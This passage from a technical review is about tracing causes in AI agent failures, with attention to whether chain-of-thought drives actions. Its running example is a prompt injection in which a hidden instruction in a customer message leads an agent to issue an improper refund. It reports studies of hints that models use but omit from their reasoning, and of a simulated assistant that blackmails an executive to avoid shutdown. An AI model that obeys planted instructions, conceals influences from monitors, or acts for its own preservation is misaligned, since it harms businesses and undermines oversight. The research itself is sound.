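Naagarajan and Streif used replay to check each failed customer-service run for a decisive step, which they defined more strictly as the first database change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right final state. In the refund run, this would be event 4 if the agent has no way to cancel a refund. Only 66 of 596 failures had such a step. When they scored only failures with a verified step, the accuracy of always naming the last step fell to near chance.

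The other 530 failures may still have had causes. For example, correcting an agent's decision to give up early could rescue the run, so Zhang and colleagues' definition might select that decision. A label therefore depends heavily on the definition used. When Naagarajan and Streif told a language-model judge to treat the point of giving up as decisive, its accuracy on one set of airline runs rose from 41% to 85%. Its earlier accuracy was low mainly because it had been using a different definition, not because it had misread the runs.

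A single label can also miss other errors. In the TRAIL collection, 81% of the runs contain more than one error, with an average of four. *CausalFlow* relies on successful repairs instead of labels because nobody observes the true causal steps directly. *ReplayRCA* (2026) builds a benchmark on the same principle. It replaces the human label with the outcome of a replay, which a program checks without a language-model judge. The replay tests whether changing the step changes the result, provided control reruns rule out luck.

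### Full logs against partial logs

Some of the errors on Who&When may occur because its logs contain what each agent produced but not the full input it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark that records both. With the full record, a language model identified the decisive step in 28% of failures and the responsible agent in 62%. With only the outputs, the figures fell to 16% and 51%, close to what Zhang and colleagues reported for the same model.

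The paper concludes that the important thing to log is the context of each model call, rather than the agent's written reasoning. The context can show whether an agent made a mistake or received information that was already incomplete or altered. For example, if the refund agent's context contained only half of the policy page, an investigator should look at the program that shortened it. If the log contained only the agent's outputs, the same refund would look as if the agent had misread the policy.

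*TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) is designed to isolate this effect. It shows a model two versions of the evidence from the same run, with the same label, so a difference in accuracy can't come from one set of failures being easier than another.

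## Conditions for treating chain-of-thought as a cause

If the log includes the model's written reasoning, an investigator has to decide whether that text belongs in the graph as a cause. Suppose the shop had kept the text between events 3 and 4, and it read: "The message says a manager approved this, so the 30-day limit does not apply. I will issue the refund." The text agrees with the refund, but that is weak evidence that it caused the refund. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) found that models often write intermediate results that match their answers, but don't reliably revise the answer when someone edits those results.

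### Three uses of the same text

People cite a passage like this in three ways, and each needs different evidence.

Investigators may treat the chain-of-thought as tokens that the model received before it produced the refund request. To show that these tokens affected the request, an investigator needs a record of the context and a replay in which changing the text changes the refund rate. The change can be of any kind, including replacing the whole passage with dots.

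Investigators may treat a statement in the chain-of-thought as a reason for the agent's action. For example, they may claim that the idea of a manager's approval made a refund more likely, however the model phrased it. Testing this claim requires replays that change the meaning and the wording separately.

An investigator may also treat the chain-of-thought as a description of the network's internal computation, for example as proof that the network used the manager's approval in reaching its decision. Editing the text can't confirm this, so the investigator has to compare the passage with the network's activations.

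A passage can pass one of these tests and fail another. Extra tokens might help regardless of what they mean, because they give the network more passes before it acts. A false account can also be a real cause. The hidden instruction might lead the model to write "the item arrived damaged", and that invented reason might then make a refund more likely. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found something similar with hints planted in test questions. Reasoning that never mentioned the hint still carried part of its effect. They argue that such reasoning may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short narrative can't list everything that influenced the network. An accurate account may have no effect if the network had already selected the refund before the model wrote the reason.

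Monitoring requires less than any of these conditions. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes monitorability as whether someone can detect a property from a model's outputs, even if the reasoning doesn't causally reflect the decision. The passage could alert the shop to a planted instruction without being a cause of the refund.

### Five conditions

Before drawing an arrow from the stated reason to the refund, an investigator should check five conditions:

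1. The text is the model's original reasoning, not a summary of it.
2. It came before the refund request and was in the context that produced the request.
3. Changing its meaning changes the refund rate.
4. Rewording it without changing its meaning leaves the rate about the same.
5. The investigator has measured how much of the message's effect bypasses it.

A good log can show that the text is original and was in the context, but the other conditions require experiments. If rewording the text changes the agent's behavior as much as changing its meaning does, the text can stay in the graph as tokens but not as a reason. If nobody has measured how much the hidden instruction affected behavior without going through the reasoning, readers may assume that it worked entirely through the reasoning and that a check on the reasoning would have stopped it.

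Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, divide the problem in a similar way. For a prompt P, reasoning C and answer A, they define three properties:

- Sufficiency: the reasoning leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so H(A | C) is low.
- Completeness: once we know the reasoning, the prompt tells us almost nothing more about the answer, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- Necessity: the answer depends causally on the reasoning.

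H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and I for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The example passage is sufficient because it announces the refund, but the model might have issued the refund without writing the passage. Jia and colleagues point out that transcripts alone can't establish necessity. Testing for it requires changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

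### Direct and indirect effects

The reasoning is a mediator between the customer's message and the refund. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) defines two quantities, for any cause, mediator and outcome, that an investigator can use to measure the part of the message's effect that bypasses the reasoning. The natural direct effect is the change in the outcome when the cause changes but the mediator keeps the value it would have had without the change. The natural indirect effect is the change in the outcome when the cause stays the same but the mediator takes the value it would have had if the cause had changed. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland had already defined the direct effect in 1992, calling it the "pure direct effect".

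In medicine these effects are hard to measure. Pearl's example is a drug that causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. To find the drug's natural direct effect, a researcher would have to give each treated patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken without the drug. Observing that amount requires testing the same patient both with and without treatment, which is rarely possible.

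A language model can go through both conditions, because it keeps nothing from one run to the next. The investigator runs the agent on the message with the hidden instruction (the injected message) and on the same message without it (the clean message), and saves the reasoning from each. They then place either reasoning after either message and let the model choose its next action. Let R(a, b) be the refund rate when the context holds message a and reasoning that the model wrote in response to message b:

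R(a, b) = Σ꜀ P(c | b) P(refund | a, c)

The sum is over possible reasoning texts c, and in practice the investigator averages over a sample of them. Pearl proves that experiments can identify the natural direct effect if the mediator's natural value is independent of how the outcome would respond to each setting, once relevant background variables are held fixed. A standard sampler meets this condition because it draws the noise for the action independently of the noise for the reasoning.

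Zaman and Srivastava used this method on multiple-choice questions. They added a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". They then paired the original question with the reasoning written for the hinted question, and the hinted question with the reasoning written for the original. In each case they measured how much the probability of the hinted answer changed.

Suppose the shop gets these refund rates, with the same order record and policy page in every context:

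| | Reasoning from the clean message | Reasoning from the injected message |
|---|---|---|
| Clean message | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Injected message | 0.15 | 0.80 |

The effects of the hidden instruction are:

- Total effect: 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75
- Natural direct effect: 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10
- Natural indirect effect: 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55
- Interaction: 0.80 − 0.60 − 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.10

The interaction is the part of the effect that appears only when the instruction and the reasoning it prompted are both present. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* defines it with the same formula. The interaction can be the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example of a drug that activates a protein and then needs that protein to attack the disease. Neither the drug nor the protein works alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the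 drug cures people.

The split also depends on the starting point. If the investigator starts with the injected message and the reasoning it produced, deleting the instruction lowers the refund rate from 0.80 to 0.60, and replacing the reasoning lowers it from 0.80 to 0.15. These drops of 0.20 and 0.65 sum to more than the total effect of 0.75 because each removes the interaction. The share that passed through the reasoning is 73% (0.55/0.75) from one starting point and 87% (0.65/0.75) from the other. A filter that deletes the instruction after the model has finished reasoning would still leave a refund rate of 0.60.

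The mixed contexts can be unnatural. When the example passage follows a clean message, it refers to a manager's approval that the message doesn't mention, and the model may detect the contradiction. Zaman and Srivastava reduced this problem by studying reasoning that didn't mention the hint. The method also requires supplying outside reasoning as the model's own, which isn't possible with services that accept only their own encrypted reasoning.

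An investigator could instead paste one fixed text after both messages, which gives a controlled direct effect. This can differ from the natural direct effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug that works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the patient would take no aspirin without the drug, but the controlled direct effect is not zero when aspirin is held at a fixed dose that lets the drug work.

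Runs with several stretches of reasoning are harder to analyze. Suppose the agent reasons before reading the policy and again before issuing the refund. The investigator might want to isolate the message's influence on the refund through the earlier reasoning and then the later reasoning, leaving out any direct influence of the earlier reasoning on the refund. Pearl shows that the probabilities don't generally determine such path-specific effects, even without hidden common causes.

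### What counts as changing the reason

The phrase "changing the reason" doesn't specify a single intervention, because many texts express the same reason and many others lack it. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, illustrate the problem with a hypothetical example in which LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it. Researchers who know only about total cholesterol might test a diet that sets it to "medium". The probability of heart disease is 0.8 if the diet does this with high LDL and low HDL, but 0.1 if it does so with low LDL and high HDL. The rate in the whole population is about 0.48, so setting total cholesterol to "medium" could raise or lower the risk. A randomized trial of one diet would not show that another diet could have the opposite effect.

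Reasoning text raises the same difficulty. Suppose the investigator edits the sentence about the manager, removes everything after it, and lets the model continue from there. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses this kind of test on written reasoning. Cutting the later text matters here, because otherwise "I will issue the refund" would remain in the context and might produce the refund by itself. The results might be:

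| Sentence about the manager | Refund rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 |
| "According to the message, a manager signed off, so we can waive the 30-day limit" | 0.79 |
| Deleted | 0.50 |
| "The message says a manager approved this, but I can't confirm it" | 0.15 |

Rewording the sentence makes almost no difference, which supports treating it as a reason. But removing that reason has an effect of either 30 or 65 percentage points, depending on the replacement. Reporting both figures, with the texts that produced them, is more informative. Spirtes and Scheines likewise recommend giving the whole range of effects, or saying that the effect is indeterminate, rather than giving one value without a warning.

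Sometimes the ambiguity is harmless. In another version of the cholesterol example, every way of reaching a medium total gives the same probability of heart disease, 0.3, so the effect is determinate. An investigator can check for this by trying many edits that express the same new reason and comparing the outcomes. But agreement on one outcome doesn't guarantee agreement on others, since the edits might all give the same refund rate but lead to different confirmations.

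An edit to the chain of thought that doesn't change the outcome is also hard to interpret, because a model trained to check its own work may detect and correct the altered step.

Combining too much text into one variable can even obscure the direction of an arrow. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives an example with two averages, X and Y, where one part of X influences Y and one part of Y influences X. Which average appears to be the cause depends on which parts someone can change. An agent that thinks between tool calls has the same structure, because its early reasoning affects the order lookup and the lookup's result affects its later reasoning. A graph with one node for "the reasoning" and one for "the tool calls" would have no single correct arrow between them, so each stretch of reasoning needs its own node. Research on causal abstraction studies more generally when such high-level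 variables are valid.

### Designs that force the answer through the text

A developer can also build the system so that less of the prompt's influence bypasses the reasoning. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this by restricting attention, the operation that lets each position in the text draw on earlier ones. While the model writes its answer, it can attend to the reasoning but not to the instructions.

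Even if the model can't attend to its instructions while answering, a hidden instruction could still affect the answer through reasoning that never mentions it. The network computed its activations for the reasoning while it could still attend to the instructions, so those activations may carry information that the words don't express. Deleting the instructions and letting the model read only its reasoning would prevent this, but Wang and colleagues found that blocking attention gave better accuracy and better scores on their tests of faithfulness. Deletion does help an investigator, because the log then contains all the text behind the answer. Jia and colleagues block the direct route from prompt to answer only while updating the model's weights. Their trained models can still attend to the prompt, so the method encourages reliance on the reasoning without guaranteeing it.

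*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024) goes further by training a model to answer from a limited amount of reasoning without seeing the question. Training raised accuracy on the GSM8K math problems from 19.6% to 57.1%. On average, results were within about 3 to 4 percentage points of those from a version that could also see the question. If the shop's agent worked this way, the two rows of refund rates above would be identical, and the direct effect would be zero. The model could still learn to hide information in its choice of words. The paper argues that its training method discourages this, and a rewording test could help detect it, because a paraphrase would probably destroy the hidden information.

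Executed programs give the strongest guarantee. In *Logic-LM* (2023), a language model translates a problem into a formal language, and a deterministic solver solves it. The shop could have its agent fill in the order date, the amount and whether a manager approved the refund, and let ordinary code decide. The code would guarantee that those fields determine the refund. The hidden instruction could still lead the model to enter a false approval, and the log wouldn't show why. But the shop could check that field against its own records before paying the refund.

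### Reasoning in continuous vectors

Some experimental models do part of their reasoning without producing any text. In one design, Coconut, the model feeds the vector from its final layer back in as the next input instead of converting it into a token. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes this as eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ), where hₜ is the vector at step t and g either leaves it unchanged or applies a learned transformation. Another design, CODI, trains a model to compress written reasoning into such vectors. Two runs of models like these can therefore have identical text but be in different states.

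When an agent reasons in vectors rather than text, the conditions for treating its reasoning as a cause mostly fail. There is no original text, and any translation of the vectors into words is a separate variable, as a summary would be. An investigator who has saved the vectors can still intervene on them, and could swap them between prompts to estimate direct and indirect effects. But varying meaning and wording independently requires knowing which vectors mean the same thing.

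Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, tested Coconut and CODI on small models by setting one of six vectors to zero and letting the rest of the computation run. On GSM8K, this changed the answer in 10% to 20% of cases or more for several models. On commonsense questions, the rate was mostly under 10%. The test shows that a vector affected the answer but doesn't identify the reason it represented.

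Li and colleagues also measured how changing one step affected later ones. In written reasoning, each step usually had the strongest influence on the next. When the steps were vectors, the strongest influence often skipped steps, so the order of the vectors in time is an even less reliable guide to the causal graph.

### Reasoning inferred afterward

The actual log of the refund run contains no reasoning, so an investigator might ask a model to supply some. *Watson* (Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that does this for agents whose models act without writing any reasoning. A surrogate agent with the same model and settings receives the original prompt and output, and fills in reasoning that "could have led" from one to the other. If the model can't fill in text between the two, the surrogate reasons from the prompt alone, and the tool discards any attempt that ends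 in a different output.

Watson then checks the result against the prompt. It removes one part of the prompt at a time, often a sentence, and measures how much the model's output probabilities shift. A language-model judge rejects reasoning that neglects the most influential parts or focuses on the least influential ones.

Removing parts of the prompt is a real intervention, and it could show that the hidden instruction influenced the refund. That would support a causal arrow from the message to the refund, but not one from the surrogate's reasoning, which was never in the agent's context. Several explanations can also fit the same influential sentence. The agent might have believed that a manager approved the refund, or simply obeyed the instruction. The planted text is central to both explanations, so both could pass the check.

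The investigator should therefore treat the inferred reasoning as a hypothesis. They could insert it before the refund request in a replay and see whether it raises the refund rate. Even a large effect would show only that this reasoning can produce the refund, not that the agent reasoned that way in the original run.

### The case that written reasoning is secondary

In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) argues that researchers should look for reasoning mainly in the network's changing internal states and treat the text as a partial view of them. In some studies, researchers could predict from a model's activations whether its answer would be correct before it had written out the relevant reasoning. In others, they improved reasoning by adjusting a few internal features, without asking for written steps. On some tasks, meaningless filler tokens preserved much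 of the benefit of written reasoning, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from the extra computation.

Wang presents this as a default hypothesis and makes an exception for systems that build the text into the process, such as those with a solver. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give a broader reason to take the text seriously. They argue that a standard transformer can do only a limited number of sequential steps between tokens, so a long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through the text. They accept that other relevant reasoning may remain unwritten. Their argument also helps little with the refund, since deciding to obey a one-line instruction may need no written steps.

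For a graph of an agent's run, the two views are partly compatible. Editing the written reasoning can change the network's internal state and thereby the action, so the text can be a cause even if most of the reasoning happens in the activations. It remains disputed whether the text has this effect because of its meaning.

Wang sets a demanding standard for showing that a reasoning step causes the answer. The experimenter has to change the step's meaning while keeping the amount of computation the same, and show that the answer changes. The experimenter also has to show that extra computation without that meaning doesn't have the same effect, and that the answer wasn't already settled inside the network before it wrote the step. In the refund run, this would mean replacing the sentence about the manager with others of equal length, and checking whether the activations already predicted a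 refund before the model wrote it.

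## Experiments on whether chain-of-thought drives answers and actions

Most experiments on written reasoning meet only part of Wang's standard. Researchers have added hints to prompts, planted errors in the reasoning, and sampled many continuations from the same sentence. They usually measured answers to test questions, and only a few measured actions comparable to issuing a refund.

### Hints that the reasoning omits

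In a hint test, a model answers a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint in the prompt that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option and its reasoning doesn't give the hint as a reason, researchers count the reasoning as unfaithful. The shop could run a similar test by adding the hidden instruction to a message and checking whether the agent's reasoning mentions it.

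Several groups had found that models usually omit the hint. Zaman and Srivastava reproduced the result with three small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters (weights). This table adds up their counts across the three models and three sets of questions:

| Hint | How it gives the answer | Switched answers whose reasoning omitted the hint | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | Says that a Stanford professor favors an option | 2,420 of 2,784 (87%) | Depends on the model and questions |
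| Metadata | States the answer in data attached to the question | 4,869 of 4,886 (99.7%) | Usually direct |
| Black squares | Marks the right option in the worked examples and the suggested option in the question | 529 of 533 (99%) | Usually indirect, through the reasoning |

A language model judged whether each piece of reasoning acknowledged the hint. The researchers also labeled 100 responses by hand. Their reported error rates imply that they found 16 acknowledgments and the judge found 14, with only 5 in common. The judge's overall rate was therefore about right in that sample, but its labels for individual responses were unreliable.

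For the last column, the researchers swapped reasoning between prompts with and without the hint, using only reasoning that didn't mention the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect on the hinted answer was above zero for all three models on every set of questions. The direct effect was clearly larger for Gemma 3 4B on two of the three sets, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama 3 8B on two. The metadata hint states the answer, so a model can copy it and justify it afterward. The black squares are subtler, and Zaman and Srivastava suggest that models work them into the reasoning instead.

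Another of their tests replaced the reasoning with three dots. This changed Llama 3.2 3B's answer in 58 of 95 cases with the black squares on one set of science questions. With the metadata hint on another set, it changed 1 of Llama 3.3 70B's 471 answers. In Qwen3 32B, a model trained to reason at length, the reasoning it wrote when given the metadata hint lowered the probability of the hinted answer.

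A hidden order to issue a refund resembles the metadata hint because it states the desired result outright. If the shop's agent handled it the same way, most of the order's influence would bypass the written reasoning, and a filter that read only the reasoning could miss the order.

Zaman and Srivastava tested their view that many omissions reflect brevity by sampling 128 responses to each question and estimating the chance that at least one of 16 would acknowledge the hint. With the professor hint, this chance was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B and below 50% for the two small Llama models. With the other hints, extra samples made little difference for the small models. But a model that acknowledges the hint in only 10% of responses still has an 81% chance of doing so at least once in 16 (1 − 0.9¹⁶). An investigator usually has only one logged run, so the rate for single responses matters more.

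### How an unmentioned hint works through the text

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, examined where in the reasoning an unmentioned hint takes effect. They chose 40 questions on which a hint attributed to a professor made a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose a particular wrong answer. For each question, they picked one response that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first sentence of that response's reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish the reasoning 100 times. They then did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

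The hinted answer became more common as the researchers copied more of the reasoning, usually without a sharp jump at any one sentence. The word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, was 30% rarer when the hint was in the prompt. The researchers call this "nudged reasoning", because the hint slightly biases many choices about which facts to recall and when to reconsider. They selected only questions and responses where the hint worked, so the experiment doesn't show how common the pattern is. If the hidden instruction in the refund run worked this way, deleting any one sentence of the reasoning would make little difference, even though the whole passage had a large effect.

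The same paper reports a similar pattern in hiring decisions. Qwen3-8B read identical resumes under names that suggested different ethnicities and genders, and decided whether to offer an interview. The kinds of sentences that appeared in the reasoning statistically accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women's and White men's names. This figure comes from correlations and could be too high, because a model that already favored a candidate might write favorable sentences that had no further effect on the decision.

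### Errors planted in the reasoning

Hint tests change the prompt and examine the reasoning, but researchers can also change the reasoning itself. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu began with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They put an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

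| Questions | Accuracy without edits | Wrong answers after an edit | Wrong answers in a hand-checked sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 86.5% | 3.9% | 0% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 74.8% | 22.3% | 15% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 57.9% | 40.9% | 24% |

The hand-checked rates are lower partly because the automatic scoring sometimes marked correct answers as wrong on BIG-Bench Hard, where many answers are words or letters. The three tests still rank in the same order. Jia and Mu conclude that a model relies more on its written reasoning when the task is hard for it. Within MMLU, where the question format and the kinds of edit were the same, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

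The original comparison mixed difficulty with the type of edit. The math problems received changed numbers or operations, while the other questions received misleading sentences, such as a confident statement that a wrong option was correct. Jia and Mu therefore ran the missing combinations, using multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard as the difficult task:

| Edit | Wrong answers on GSM8K | Wrong answers on multistep arithmetic |
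|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading sentence | 6.5% | 18.6% |

The harder task had more wrong answers with both types of edit. In a regression on 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and edit type for 0.8%. Edit type still had a large effect on multistep arithmetic, where changing a number caused 46 percentage points more errors than adding a misleading sentence. On counting and true-or-false logic, changing a number caused slightly fewer errors. An edit seems to matter most when it alters something the model is using. In the refund run, changing the statement about a manager's approval in the agent's reasoning might affect the decision even if changing the price does not.

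The disruption itself could also cause errors on a hard question, regardless of what the inserted text meant. Jia and Mu found that the continuations that went wrong reused more of the inserted words than those that ignored the edit, which suggests the models were following the error. Earlier edits also caused more wrong answers. Across all three tests, 33.5% of edits a quarter of the way through led to a wrong answer, compared with 22.5% of edits three quarters of the way through.

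Late edits may have a weaker effect because the model has settled on an answer before it finishes writing. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) used models' activations to estimate when this happened. Replacing steps written after that point changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which is within the range of chance.

A model may also keep its original answer by correcting the error in its written reasoning, and Jia and Mu couldn't reliably measure how often this happened. A language-model judge classified between 4% and 89% of the correct continuations as ignoring the edit, depending on its instructions.

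The results also differed between models. For Llama 3.1 8B, edits led to wrong answers in 12.4% of continuations on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained on long reasoning, the rates were 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%. Jia and Mu suggest that this training taught the model to check its work. But they edited only the solution that this model writes after its main thinking. If the original thinking was still in the context, the model could have recovered the correct step from it.

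### Edited rubrics and program traces

When researchers edit free-form reasoning, it is often hard to say what answer should follow. *Breaking the Chain* avoids this problem by using tasks where an intermediate result fully determines the answer. In one task, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking each rubric item true or false and adding up the points. If the researchers reverse one mark, only one new total is correct.

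They tested 12 models and compared each answer with the model's own intermediate result, then with the edited one. The percentages are averages across the models:

| Task | Intermediate result | Answer matched it before the edit | Answer matched both before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Marked rubric | 63% | 46% |
| Checking factual claims | Answers to smaller questions | 70% | 46% |
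| Checking statements against tables | Database-style query | 29% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output | Step-by-step record of its variables | 46% | 23% |

The largest model, Qwen3-235B, showed the biggest drop on the programming task, from 74% to 16%. It could probably work out the output from the code without using the record. Giving the correct output when the record has been falsified is not necessarily a failure, since the code is better evidence. The same kind of conflict arises if an investigator edits the refund agent's reasoning to deny that a manager approved the refund, but the customer's message still claims the approval. The agent may ignore the edit because it gives more weight to the message.

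Telling the models to treat the intermediate result as authoritative didn't reliably help. Training them on examples of following edits worked better on some tasks. After this training, the share of cases in which Qwen3-8B's grades matched the rubric both before and after the edit rose from 52% to 73%, but the share on factual claims stayed near 30%.

The models generally followed edits more often when the edit introduced an error than when it corrected one. However, the researchers could correct only the intermediate results that a model had got wrong, so they tested corrections on different cases, which may have been harder.

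### Thoughts inserted into reasoning models

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted text into the thinking of three reasoning models. They used 50 requests whose answers almost always include a particular item, such as Einstein for "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century". They inserted an instruction to leave that item out, with either a plausible reason, such as the misuse of Einstein's name by pseudoscientific groups, or an extreme one, such as hatred of humans. They then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item.

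| Model | Item included, no insertion | Item included, plausible reason | Item included, extreme reason | Influence admitted, plausible reason | Influence admitted, extreme reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The inserted text clearly affected the answers, but the reasons in it may not have. Both versions contained an order to avoid the item, and the two Qwen models obeyed almost equally often with either reason. A fairer test of the reasons would leave out the order. In the refund run, this would mean inserting "a manager approved this" without "I will issue the refund".

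When the models didn't admit the influence, they usually gave another explanation, such as wanting a more diverse list. The admission rates may be too low. The paper describes asking the question only when the model had left the item out, but it also reports 30,000 follow-up questions, one for every run with an insertion. If that count is right, DeepSeek-R1 was sometimes asked to explain omissions it hadn't made. Even so, Qwen3-235B usually admitted the plausible reason and seldom the extreme one. The shop shouldn't rely on asking its agent afterward why it issued the refund, because the agent writes a new answer that may leave out what influenced its decision.

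### Resampling one sentence at a time

Planted errors and inserted thoughts both come from outside the model. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used only text that the model wrote itself. To measure the importance of a sentence, they restarted the model just before it and sampled 100 continuations. They compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the sentence. The model often writes the same idea again in different words, so they excluded continuations whose first new sentence was too similar to the original. The importance of sentence Sᵢ is:

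importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

Here A is the final answer when the sentence stays in, A′ is the answer when the model writes Tᵢ instead, and ≉ means the two sentences differ in meaning. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are the same. For a yes-or-no outcome such as a refund, the difference between the two rates is easier to interpret.

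The study used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 20 solutions to ten math problems, averaging 144 sentences. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning and forced an immediate answer, calculations seemed to matter most. When they used resampling instead, planning sentences and expressions of doubt mattered more. Once the model has a plan, it usually does the required calculation anyway, so removing one attempt at the calculation changes little. This is also why Shah objected to blaming the refund call.

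### Why deleted ideas reappear

Excluding a similar first sentence doesn't stop the idea from returning later. In the refund run, deleting the sentence about the manager leaves the customer's message in the context, so the model can still generate a similar sentence from the claim in that message. In the hypothetical replay from the previous section, deletion lowered the refund rate from 0.80 to 0.50. Suppose the idea came back in half of those continuations and the refund rate in that half was still 0.80. The rate in the other half would then be 0.20, since 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.50. The refund rate would therefore differ by 60 percentage points between continuations with and without the idea, compared with the 30-point drop measured after deletion alone.

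Macar and colleagues handle this by resampling repeatedly. Each time a similar sentence appears, they restart the model from that point, and they count how many restarts it takes for the idea to stop appearing. They then measure the outcome in continuations where the idea never returned.

They applied the method to a simulated office assistant that reads the company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and will shut it down that afternoon. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 responses in which the assistant blackmailed the executive. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", usually disappeared within one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects. The simpler measure from *Thought Anchors* had shown little difference between the two types.

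The method partly explains why plans show the larger effect, because a continuation in which no blackmail plan ever appears will rarely end in blackmail, whether or not the original planning sentence caused the outcome. The same selection affects the refund calculation above. In the continuations where the idea never returned, the model may also have paid more attention to the policy, so the 60-point difference could be too large. The finding about self-preservation is also limited, as the researchers acknowledge, because editing the text can't rule out that a model pursues self-preservation without writing about it.

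### A cheaper estimate

Resampling is expensive. A response of 144 sentences with 100 continuations from each point requires 14,400 partial rewrites. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, propose a method called AttriCoT that generates no new text. It divides the prompt and the response into units, usually sentences, and removes them one at a time. After each removal, the model reads the remaining text once and calculates how probable each later unit would have been. The method then fits this equation for every unit yₜ of the response:

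log P(yₜ) = Σₛ αₛₜ I(xₛ) + Σ_τ β_τₜ I(y_τ) + γₜ + uₜ

Each xₛ is a unit of the prompt, and each y_τ is an earlier unit of the response. I equals 1 if a unit is present and 0 if it is missing, γₜ is a constant, and uₜ is the remaining variation. The coefficients α and β show how much each earlier unit raises the probability of yₜ, so they form a weighted causal graph. The method takes one pass through the model for each unit in the prompt and response, or around 150 passes for the 144-sentence response if the prompt is short.

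An investigator with the full context and a model that reports token probabilities could apply AttriCoT to the refund run, using its five events as the units. AttriCoT keeps all the later text in place when it removes a passage, so if the sentence about the manager disappears while "I will issue the refund" remains, the refund call will still look probable. The method therefore measures how directly each passage supports the exact words that followed, while resampling measures how the passage changes what happens next. Like NeuroTaint, AttriCoT removes one source at a time, so it also misses causes that can replace each other.

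Wei and colleagues tested the rankings by removing the highest-ranked units and measuring how far the probability of the later text fell. On GSM8K, AttriCoT did 3% to 19% better than the stronger version of a method from *Thought Anchors* that hides one sentence at a time from the model's attention. The test somewhat favors AttriCoT because it measures nearly the same quantity that AttriCoT estimates. Wei and colleagues didn't compare AttriCoT with full resampling. The four models they tested had 8 to 14 billion parameters.

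### Why unnatural edits can mislead in both directions

Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern and similar ideas into reasoning that was heading toward blackmail or whistleblowing. Sentences that they wrote themselves, or took from another model or a different response by the same model, barely changed the final outcome. Sentences resampled from the model at the point where they were inserted, and so likely to occur there, had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail entirely.

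A separate measure shows how often the model continued its previous line of thought as if the inserted sentence weren't there:

| Source of the inserted sentence | Ignored in blackmail runs | Ignored in whistleblowing runs | Ignored on math problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model's reasoning | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different response | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
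| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In the blackmail and whistleblowing runs, the model ignored artificial sentences more often than resampled ones, so an investigator who used artificial sentences could conclude too quickly that the reasoning had no influence. On the math problems, the model ignored resampled sentences most often. Macar and colleagues suggest that correcting a calculation depends less on context than changing strategy does.

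Text is the only channel from one step to the next, so a given sentence has the same effect at a given point whether a person or the model wrote it. The difference in effect must come from which sentences the researchers inserted. "But I'm not sure" could follow almost anything, while a resampled sentence such as "However, that's speculative" responds to the plan the model has just written. Resampling may therefore work better partly because its objections are more relevant, rather than because its wording is more natural.

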